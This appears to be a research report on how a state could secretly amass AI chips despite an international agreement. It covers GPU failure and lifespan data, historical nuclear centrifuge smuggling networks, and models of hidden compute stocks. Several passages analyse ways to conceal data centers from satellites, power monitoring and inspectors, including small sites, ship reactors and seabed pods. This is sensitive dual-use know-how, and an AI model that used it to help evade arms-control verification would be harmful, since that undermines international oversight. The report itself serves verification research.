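Real results would be somewhat worse than the table shows. Technicians damage some parts while moving them, and a GPU from a broken server may have a hidden fault. Stripping parts is also harder in an NVL72 rack, where GPUs share boards with the host processors.

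### Training time lost to failures

Even a failure that destroys no hardware stops the run and wastes the work done since the last saved copy. With one interruption every 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop every five hours. Lablup's cluster saved a copy about every 2.2 hours, so an average failure would waste 1.1 hours of work, and reloading the saved copy typically took another half hour. At those rates, the 10,000-chip cluster would spend about 71% of its time on useful training. Meta achieved more than 90% for Llama 3 and more than 85% in the main training stage of Muse Wonder.

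Running out of spares would be much more damaging. If every other interruption also meant an eight-hour wait for a server repair, useful time would fall to about 41%. Lablup's training job, for example, needed 60 servers at once, and automatic restarts failed repeatedly when fewer were available.

A program can prevent such waits by setting aside spare servers from the start. Cui and colleagues calculated that a large cluster with Delta's reliability would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. For 10,000 chips, that means 500 to 2,000 spares sitting idle in an ordinary week. As spares fail, the program has to replace them with servers from the training run, which slows the run in small steps.

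Slow chips are harder to deal with than dead ones because they may produce no error message, yet all the other chips wait for them at every training step. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, where such slowdowns affected 59% of jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs and made those jobs take about 35% longer on average. A few machines seem to cause much of the trouble. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times its operators left a server out of a run. A program would retire those three if it had spares, but otherwise it might have to keep using them.

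Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results. In the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which Meta's engineers traced to seven servers. Some investigations took several days.

Skill can make up for much of this. *ReviveMoE* reports that Meta's engineers spent 56% of the time dealing with failures during the training of OPT-175B, even though Meta was a normal Nvidia customer. By Llama 3, the company had automated the work so well that its staff had to make a major intervention only three times in 54 days. Chinese developers have made similar progress. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the phone maker vivo, describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults and excluding bad machines before large runs.

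Outside experts can still save a program months of frustration. At first, starting a training run on Lablup's cluster took more than eight hours, a problem that had not appeared in tests with two to four servers. Specialists from five organisations, including Nvidia and the maker of the storage system, compared their data and cut the time to under eight minutes, but a secret program could not bring in all of them.

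### How long the chips last

Estimates of a GPU's working life differ widely. Sayers (2026) gives one to three years in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. Zeoli traces that claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect, and cites much better evidence against it. Google kept renting out P100s, which Nvidia launched in 2016, until September 2026. Alphabet's head of AI infrastructure has said that the company's own accelerators run at full load after seven or eight years. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 27,756 V100s were busy more than 80% of the time for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a memory error that the chip could not correct.

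These examples show that many chips can last that long, but not what share of them do. Google could have replaced hundreds of failed P100s without anyone outside the company noticing. The Oak Ridge figure counts only memory errors.

Titan, an older Oak Ridge supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, did much worse. Its 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to a study cited in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. At that rate, roughly 30% a year, a hidden program with 10,000 chips and no repairs would have about 3,400 left after three years. Titan's later replacement GPUs lasted longer, so the original ones may have had a particular weakness. Someone who bought such a batch from a smuggler could not demand new chips from the manufacturer, as a legitimate buyer could.

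Nobody yet knows how H100s or Blackwells hold up after five years of hard use, because none are that old. Results for earlier chips may not carry over. The newer ones draw much more power, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. The annual loss rate may also rise with age as solder joints crack and fans wear out, so a low rate in the first three years would not guarantee a low one in the sixth. Owners will find out in late 2027 and 2028, when the first large groups of H100s reach five years, unless they have replaced those chips with faster ones by then.

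## Nuclear procurement networks: Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya

AI chip smuggling has been documented for only about four years, whereas governments have bought equipment for secret uranium plants since the 1970s. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all relied on foreign suppliers. Pakistan built a bomb, and Iran built a large enrichment plant. War stopped Iraq before it had a plant, and Libya paid for a plant that it never ran.

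### What a centrifuge needs

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing the nuclear material as the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, but bomb designers want around 90% uranium-235. A gas centrifuge separates the two by spinning uranium gas in a thin cylinder called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas only slightly, operators pipe it through long series of centrifuges called cascades.

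The rotor turns so fast that it must be made of strong aluminium or special steel. It also needs precise bearings, vacuum pumps to remove the air around it, and frequency converters (or inverters) to supply its motor with high-frequency current. Countries with little industry had to buy most of these materials and parts abroad. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimates in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that 5,000 basic centrifuges could produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one early bomb.

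### Pakistan

Pakistan's effort became urgent after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and information about suppliers in 1975. A British MP said in a debate (Hansard, 1979) that the most important thing Khan learned may have been where to buy parts that Pakistan could not make.

In an early purchase in 1976, the Dutch company Van Doorne Transmissie reportedly supplied 6,200 steel tubes, according to a 1980 American cable in the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair*. The Dutch government had told parliament about the exports without naming the supplier, but a law student identified the company.

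When Western governments tightened their export controls in the late 1970s, Pakistan began to buy individual components instead of complete units. It also bought unfinished pieces, which the rules did not always cover (Fitzpatrick, 2007, *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*). Fitzpatrick edited *Nuclear Black Markets*, a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London.

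Whether the plant worked could depend on its inverters, which accounted for about half a percent of its estimated cost. Emerson, an American firm with a British factory, had a £1.25 million contract (about $2.4 million) to supply 12 large ones, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a 1978 Foreign Office file. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* gave a rough estimate of at least $500 million for the whole plant.

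British officials disagreed about how much a ban would achieve. A note summarised in *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023) judged that Pakistan would need significantly longer to make inverters than to buy them. But another document, summarised in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), points out that Pakistan already had similar inverters from an earlier contract, as well as engineers trained to repair them. It says an ordinary electronics manufacturer could make more. It also warns of job losses at Emerson, so it may have played down the value of a ban.

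Britain announced a ban in November 1978 and asked other governments to do the same. The next month, the CIA warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main parts it lacked. The Wilson Center describes the British effort as "too little, too late". The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khan later claimed that the plant was producing weapons-grade uranium by 1982.

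Pakistan kept buying parts long after it had the bomb. A Dutch businessman reportedly sent it 10,000 unfinished bearings in 2001, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms* (2006), though a court acquitted him of that charge. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes Pakistan's program as still dependent on foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments.

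### Iraq

Iraq turned to centrifuges after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. According to Fitzpatrick, front companies in Iraq and across Europe posed as the final customers. Two or three of them often tried to buy the same item, so that one refusal would not stop the program. The American branch of an Italian bank gave Iraq credit on very favorable terms. Fitzpatrick reports that buyers for secret nuclear programs often paid up to 50% above the market price, though he does not give a figure for Iraq.

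Iraq also bought suppliers. In 1987 it secretly acquired half of H+H Metalform, a German company that made machines for shaping metal into tubes. It hired German engineers too, and Kemp considers their help much better than what Khan gave his customers. Even so, Iraq had only prototypes when the Gulf War stopped the program in 1991.

Western intelligence agencies had long suspected Iraq of wanting nuclear weapons, but they missed its centrifuge program. Inspectors learned of it after the war, when Iraq disclosed it.

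### Iran

Iran received centrifuge designs and sample machines from Khan's network in 1987. The designs were for the P1, an aluminium centrifuge that Pakistan later replaced with a better steel model, the P2. In 1994 or 1995 Khan asked B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, to ship two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. According to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir told police that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases.

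Albright and Hinderstein report in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) that Iran got about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. Together they could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for only about a quarter of a bomb a year. If all of these cast-offs came in Tahir's containers, Iran paid about $6,000 each, or about $9,000 in 2012 money. That is five times what a German company had asked in 1959 for new centrifuges of similar performance, which it offered at $235 each, or about $1,800 in 2012 money by Kemp's conversion.

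The purchase let Iran skip years of research but also committed it to a difficult design. Khan's drawings lacked important manufacturing details, and Iran's version of the P1 centrifuge broke often. By outside estimates, Iran normally lost up to about 10% of its centrifuges a year, compared with the 1 to 5% that seems likely for AI chips in a well-run cluster. Iran could replace broken centrifuges because it had learned to make them itself. By 2009 it had installed more than 8,000 at its Natanz plant.

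Western intelligence agencies suspected Pakistani help by the early 1990s, yet the program continued. The public did not learn of Natanz until 2002.

### Libya

Libya tried to develop a centrifuge with a foreign expert from the early 1980s until 1992, but failed to produce one that worked. It then bought centrifuges from Khan. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Libya received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997. Libya first tested a single machine successfully in October 2000. By April 2002 it had begun cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines but completed none, and then moved the equipment for security reasons.

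Libya nevertheless ordered 5,000 P2s in or after September 2000 and later doubled the order. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 10,000 could have enriched enough uranium for more than ten bombs a year. Each P2 had about 100 different components, so the network had to deliver roughly a million parts. It divided the work among factories and middlemen in 13 countries.

The Malaysian company SCOPE, with about 30 permanent staff, made 14 kinds of aluminium part for about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million). Its managers told police they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia's nuclear experts could not tell from photographs that the parts were for centrifuges.

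On October 4, 2003, authorities searched the German-owned ship BBC China at Taranto, Italy, and seized five containers, which held 2,208 centrifuge casings but only 1,056 of the stationary tubes that go inside. Libya renounced its weapons program that December. It had received two sample P2 centrifuges in 2000, but no rotors for the 10,000 it had ordered. A South African workshop had tried and failed to make the rotors.

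Libya did not have some other parts that it had ordered. An American official said the suppliers might have cheated Libya, Libya might have returned the parts, or someone else might have them, according to the Arms Control Association. Khan reportedly received $100 million from Libya, Fitzpatrick told Dawn.

Libya would have been short of uranium gas even if the rotors had arrived. It had obtained about two tonnes and could not make more. That amount contained roughly 10 to 14 kilograms of uranium-235, depending on whether the gas was natural or slightly enriched, which was too little for one bomb of the size Kemp assumes.

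### Why complete machines were not enough

Libya took more than three years to run one centrifuge successfully, although 20 had arrived already assembled. British engineers in the early 1960s, with no earlier experience of centrifuges and a technical staff of no more than 15, took about 15 months to develop one they could mass-produce.

Part of the explanation is that Libya lacked tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* distinguishes it from explicit knowledge, which documents can convey. The network gave Libya drawings, machine tools and some training, including two trips to Spain for seven or eight technicians. But Libya had few people who could work out why a machine had failed. Fitzpatrick thinks the arrangement would have kept Libya dependent on Khan's advice for many years, which was good for the network's profits.

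### Informers and sabotage

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the Khan network by 2000. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who oversaw production at SCOPE, later said he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment on the BBC China. At the factory, he had taken back his drawings whenever a part was finished, but this precaution could not stop Tinner himself from informing on the network.

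Fear of informers could also stop a sale. Khan offered Iraq designs and equipment in October 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. They later told inspectors the sample never came.

A seizure did not necessarily stop the other suppliers. Tahir said that electrical equipment from Turkey was on the same ship as the seized containers and still reached Libya. He said that another delivery he had arranged two weeks later also arrived.

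Governments that discover a shipment can also tamper with it instead of seizing it. In 2006, about 50 Iranian centrifuges exploded after a power supply failed, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation later said that someone had manipulated the equipment. The program's reliability problems gave him a reason to blame sabotage, but several other reports describe sabotaged parts in Iran's supply chain.

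The best-documented sabotage was by Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of the worm. Natanz had no internet connection, and the worm seems to have entered through Iranian contractors whose computers it had infected first.

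Sabotage also slows work that was never sabotaged, because engineers who suspect tampering have to test good parts as well as bad ones and may blame a saboteur for their own mistakes.

### Whether the programs needed foreign parts

Kemp argues that the attention paid to Khan has misled people about how centrifuges spread. He finds that, of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 14 developed weapons-capable machines without foreign help. On average they needed about two years to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. Australia, the slowest, took nearly six years, but never had more than six people working on it.

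The simplest centrifuges needed few export-controlled parts. The British ran their first ones with hi-fi amplifiers and hired milkmen to assemble parts. Kemp calculates that an assembly line making 20 centrifuges a day could produce the 5,000 needed for a small weapons program in a year. They might cost less than $10 million, a tenth of what Libya reportedly paid Khan.

Kemp thinks Khan probably slowed Pakistan down by bringing home an advanced design that was hard to make, and later passed the same problem on to his customers. Khan also drew attention to those customers. Kemp cites an American commission's finding that a disproportionate amount of the intelligence on Libya's program concerned its purchases, while little was known about the work inside the country. By contrast, the Soviet Union opened a centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of such plants only 34 years later.

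Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) concludes that nearly all states can build basic centrifuges, so governments should concentrate on why countries want nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, an American contractor had found decades earlier that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though foreign help would make this faster.

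Other researchers disagree. Albright and Hinderstein say Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign assistance, and that Iran would probably not have succeeded without Khan. Fitzpatrick says every country with nuclear weapons had important help from technology obtained elsewhere.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Kemp counts centrifuges rather than weapons and does not count published research as foreign help. Most of the later independent programs used reports on the Soviet design that the American government had published by 1960. His figures also cover only countries that succeeded, so they cannot show how often countries try and fail, as Libya did in the first decade of its program.

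Kemp's evidence is persuasive for countries with competent engineers and managers. He accepts that other countries may struggle, and told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the hard part is running a research program. That difficulty seems to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq, so export controls may have mattered most for the countries least able to do without imports.

### How far AI chips resemble centrifuges

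| | Gas centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer receives | Often loose parts, about 100 kinds per P2 | Usually complete servers |
| Number needed | About 5,000 basic machines for one bomb a year | 10,000 or more for a large training run |
| Who can make them | Many countries, according to Kemp | A handful of companies |
| Civilian customers | Nuclear fuel companies | Cloud companies, universities and many others |
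| Effect of age | Old designs still make bomb material | Old chips fall behind new ones |

Missing parts are a smaller problem for a buyer of AI chips than they were for Libya, which needed about a million components for 10,000 centrifuges. A program can get 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers and buy most missing cables and switches from several suppliers. But a state that stockpiles chip components faces the same problem Libya did. Huawei couldn't use its dies without high-bandwidth memory, just as Libya couldn't use its centrifuge casings without rotors.

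A hidden AI program still needs skilled engineers, but a shortage of them would do less harm than in a nuclear program. A technician can start a smuggled server within hours, and a single server can run or adjust models. Less skilled engineers would get less computing from a large cluster and might need months to make it reliable, but they would probably still get some. Libya's experience is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a hidden AI program would fail completely.

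The large civilian market for AI chips gives smugglers cover that Khan's customers lacked. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, and a company can have thousands of them for ordinary reasons. Nobody outside the nuclear industry has an innocent use for thousands of assembled centrifuges. Centrifuge parts, however, are easier to disguise than chips. A customs officer who opens a box of H100s can identify them by model and serial number, whereas Malaysia's experts could not say what SCOPE had made.

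Informers remain a serious danger to a hidden program, as the guilty plea in the Supermicro front-company case suggests. A program that buys 10,000 chips from one well-placed broker has to trust that broker completely.

Chips are harder to sabotage. A manufacturer cannot damage millions of them to hurt one secret customer, so a saboteur would have to know which shipment was going to the program. The buyer could also test the chips on calculations with known answers, though rare errors would be harder to find. Meta's engineers sometimes needed days to trace wrong results to a faulty server, even though the faults were accidental.

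The cooling controls, power supplies and software would be easier targets. An offline cluster is safe from a remote shutdown command, but it can still be infected. Natanz was offline, and Iran's contractors apparently brought a worm in. A program that obtains new drivers through intermediaries could bring in a worm the same way.

Ageing affects centrifuges and AI chips differently because a bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did decades ago. Pakistan's discarded P1 centrifuges were therefore still useful to Iran, and the only drawback of their age was lower efficiency. Discarded AI chips would be useful mainly to a program that wanted a fixed capability, and the second-hand supply would grow as cloud companies replace their H100s.

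The biggest difference between centrifuges and AI chips is how hard they are to make. Kemp argued that a small team with ordinary machine tools could develop a centrifuge, so a country refused parts could make its own. Almost every country would have to buy H100s from the few companies that can make them, because the work is beyond any small team. Export controls are therefore more powerful for chips than they were for centrifuges, and a hidden AI program is exposed to the same kind of surveillance as Khan's customers were.

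This advantage may not last. Kemp thinks the technical barriers to centrifuges disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, two to three decades after Soviet engineers perfected the basic machine in 1953. Chipmaking is far harder, so it may not follow the same timetable. But a program that needed only chips as good as today's would not have to catch up with the leaders, and could wait until more countries had the tools to make them.

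## How much hidden compute the supply routes could sustain

The supply routes could probably provide a hidden program with 25,000 to 200,000 H100e for several years. Under the most generous assumptions, it might have more than a million. The range is wide because nobody knows how many chips a determined government could collect, or how well it could hide the buildings that house them.

### How small a data center must be to escape notice

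Large data centers are recognizable from above mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat, which takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove. Yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that so much cooling equipment looks odd on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do.

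| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts in the last column are based on a 2023 survey that probably missed many Chinese sites. Inspectors could visit every site in the first row within a year or two. They would struggle to visit every site in the third row, and a cluster of 100 H100s also fits in a 12-meter container, which doesn't have to be at a data center.

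The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one program, by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that picks out data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. But these were known data centers that presumably nobody had tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit is based on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

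Electricity records might also help reveal a hidden training cluster, because it draws nearly the same power day and night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an earlier study from 2024, treats energy monitoring and infrared imaging as fairly promising. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful. They calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out.

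Even a much larger site could resemble other facilities in its power use. Scher and Thiergart put the load of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, and they also run around the clock. A government could avoid the public grid altogether, for instance by using ship reactors. The US Navy has at least 100 of these, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

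### What active hiding changes

Published estimates of the largest site a state could hide range from 5,000 chips to more than 100,000. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, calls sites above 100,000 H100e "hard to hide" in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could find most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100e but could not rule out disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

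These positions are compatible, since they concern different sizes and different amounts of effort by the violator. The disagreement is over how to search. Koopmanschap and Barten would use satellites as a first filter, because they need no permission from the country being observed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They admit that nobody knows how well whistleblower programs would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The evidence from the nuclear cases is mixed. An informer exposed Libya's shipment, but inspectors learned of Iraq's centrifuges only after a war.

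A program could keep each site small, but would then need more sites. Suppose it splits 75,000 H100s among ten sites just below 10 megawatts, and each site has an independent 90% chance of escaping notice. The chance that all ten escape notice is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With 75 sites of 1,000 chips, each would need a 98.6% chance of escaping notice for the same overall odds. Smaller sites are harder to detect, but each additional site needs a building, a power supply and people who know its purpose.

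In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a hypothetical site with 100,000 H100e in 75 to 100 steel pods on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts through a cable from the shore. Seawater would cool the chips, and a current faster than about 0.17 meters per second would spread the heat enough that thermal satellites would probably not detect it. An underwater microphone might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

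Underwater pods would be much easier to detect during construction. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and monitors can track them. Repairs are an even bigger obstacle. In Microsoft's two-year test of an underwater pod, fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. But technicians could not reach the failed servers, and the pod contained no GPUs. A large training cluster constantly needs someone to reseat a plug or clean an optical fiber. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where technicians can reach the hardware.

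### Counting chips instead of buildings

Sales records provide a different kind of limit, because a program cannot hide more chips than are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could identify the owners of most of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace, leaving around a million. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

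A million chips is a generous limit on what thieves and smugglers could gather, since the missing chips probably belong to many owners in many countries. A government might be able to hide more. A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not, and Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, or 3 million. A state could take chips from a company whose purchases are fully documented and report the chips as scrapped.

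The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how many chips China could divert if it began a year before an agreement with the United States. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group expects a competent effort to obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The group stresses its uncertainty. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, but that is for a future year with far more chips than today. The same percentages of the roughly 52 million H100e expected at the end of 2026 would be 52,000 to 730,000 H100e.

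### How a hidden stock grows and shrinks

Each year a program gains some chips and loses some of those it already has. If it starts with S chips, receives I more at the end of each year and loses a share *a* of its working chips annually, then after *t* years it has

S(1 − a)ᵗ + I × [1 − (1 − a)ᵗ] ÷ a

The first term is the number of original chips that remain, and the second is the number that remain from all later deliveries. Over time the first term shrinks toward zero and the total approaches I ÷ a, the stock size at which annual losses equal annual deliveries.

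Take a program that starts with 100,000 H100e, receives 20,000 a year and loses 9% annually, the pessimistic rate derived from Meta's failure log. After three years it has about 130,000, and it can never exceed 222,000. If deliveries stop on the first day, 75,000 remain after three years. Other loss rates give very different long-term results:

| Annual loss rate | After 3 years | After 10 years | Long-run limit | After 10 years without deliveries |
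|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 153,000 | 265,000 | 1,000,000 | 82,000 |
| 9% | 130,000 | 175,000 | 222,000 | 39,000 |
| 20% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 30% | 78,000 | 68,000 | 67,000 | 3,000 |

Raising the loss rate from 2% to 9% makes only a moderate difference over three years, reducing the program's chip stock by 15%. Over ten years without deliveries, the same increase reduces the stock by more than half. The long-run limit is mostly theoretical at low loss rates because the stock approaches it so slowly. Closing half the gap to the limit takes more than seven years at a 9% loss rate and 34 years at 2%.

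The formula uses a constant loss rate. If chips bought together also wear out together, say in their seventh year, the ten-year figures are too high.

It also leaves out discovery, which could make the program lose everything at once. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the program in any given year, it has a 51% chance of lasting three years and an 11% chance of lasting ten. But a program that needs only one six-month run has an 89% chance of finishing it.

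### From chips to training runs

At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100e running for 180 days (15.6 million seconds) perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 15.6 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Whether this would break an agreement by a little or a lot depends on whose agreement it is. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from four proposals, which differ by a factor of 1,000:

| Total training FLOP banned above | Proposed by | H100s that reach it in 180 days |
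|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | About 180 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | About 1,800 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | About 180,000 |

Under the loosest limit, a program would need one or more sites that even a determined state would struggle to hide, while under the strictest it would need 23 servers, which could fit in a basement.

MIRI seems to have chosen the other rules in its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with this in mind. The draft would let governments require owners to report any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would take three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the draft requires monitoring, and more than five and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The reporting rule would be hard to enforce because a cluster of 17 H100s is far too small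 for any satellite to find. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and on technicians willing to talk.

Two of the proposals also cap computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban facilities above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about the speed of 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A facility of that size is near the smallest that satellites reliably detect. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher.

### Three scenarios

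The scenarios below apply the formula to different kinds of enforcement, all with a 9% loss rate. The starting stocks and deliveries are assumptions meant to be plausible for one well-organised state program.

| | Enforcement as weak as in 2024–25 | Chips tracked from the factory | Domestic production alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stock (H100e) | 66,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Deliveries per year (H100e) | 48,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
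| Stock after 3 years | 181,000 | 75,000 | 27,000 |
| Stock after 10 years | 351,000 | 39,000 | 68,000 |
| Power needed after 3 years | 150–240 MW | About 100 MW | About 90 MW |
| FLOP in a 180-day run after 3 years | 1 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Stock after 3 years on the most generous assumption | 1.8 million | 750,000 | 330,000 |

In the **weak enforcement** case, the program gets a tenth of all the AI chips that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, and then a tenth of the 2025 volume every year. A single supplier the size of the alleged Supermicro scheme could meet the program's yearly needs.

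The result depends mostly on the program's share of the trade. With 1% of the trade instead of 10%, the program would have 18,000 H100e after three years, and with all of it, 1.8 million. The size of the trade is the next largest uncertainty, since Epoch AI's interval for 2025 alone runs from 189,000 to 1.3 million H100e. Halving the loss rate would add only about 8% to the program's total.

This scenario describes the recent past better than the future. Smugglers' prices have risen sharply since 2025, and a program that took a tenth of the supply would compete with Chinese companies that are also short of compute.

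In the second scenario, inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, so the program has only the chips it hid beforehand, and that stock shrinks every year. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors would also have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because the program could not add new ones.

How much compute the program keeps depends almost entirely on how many chips it hides before the count. The table uses 100,000, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out at one site. If the program hid all of the million unaccounted chips, counted as one H100e each, it would still have about 750,000 after three years, compared with 7,500 if it hid 10,000.

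The longer governments wait to register chips, the more a violator could hide. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a state that can hide 0.2% of it could hide 104,000 H100e at the end of 2026 and 270,000 a year later. Governments could limit this by registering chips before they agree on anything else, and Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking existing chips early for this reason.

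The loss rate matters more here than in the other scenarios because nothing replaces the failed chips. If the program lost only 2% a year, it would have 82,000 H100e after ten years instead of 39,000. Negotiators of an agreement meant to last decades therefore can't count on hidden chips wearing out.

In the third scenario, the program has no old stock or smuggled chips and takes all its chips from its own country's plants. It takes 10,000 H100e a year, as in the earlier example in which managers at SMIC slightly understate their yield. After three years the program has 27,000 H100e, and it can never have more than 111,000.

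The amount of hidden compute depends mostly on the share of chip output that the state can hide. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 120,000 H100e in 2026, and a program that took all of it every year would have about 330,000 H100e after three years. But Huawei's customers would then get none of those chips, and people would ask where the chips had gone. Including Ascend chips with low-power memory, which are less suited to training, would raise the yearly total to about 500,000 H100e.

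China's total supply is a useful check on these numbers. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e in total by the end of 2025 through legal imports and domestic production. A domestic-only program could not have had more than that, even if it had confiscated every chip.

Ascends would also be harder to hide than H100s. In Huawei's newest system, each Ascend 950 draws about 1.6 kilowatts, so 27,000 H100e of Ascends would use almost as much power as 75,000 H100s. To stay below 10 megawatts per site, the program would need about nine sites of 3,000 H100e each. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* identifies such training as a gap in MIRI's own draft treaty.

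### How far behind the open frontier

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would have about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. The largest developers can use far more compute than that on one model. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan describes gigawatt-scale American sites with hundreds of thousands of accelerators. At 2 kilowatts per Blackwell, a one-gigawatt site could power 500,000 of them, or 1.25 million H100e. In 180 days it could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 13 times as much as the hidden cluster.

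Actual training runs are harder to compare because leading developers rarely publish their compute. In Epoch AI's records, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. If the largest runs have since grown 4.2-fold a year, McGuire's estimate of the longer-term rate, they should now exceed 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then be at most about 40% as large, and probably much smaller.

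A government that did not need to hide could use even more compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* projected that an American national project could assemble about 27 million H100e and perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, about 550 times as much as the hidden run.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario, treats secrecy as a severe handicap that worsens as long as everyone else keeps adding compute. It assumes that investigators would find 98.5% of existing chips and that a rival would use the remaining 1.5% for a secret military AI. The group calculates that the secret program would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on the monitored countries continuing to expand their compute, which they do in the scenario partly to stay ahead of anyone who cheats.

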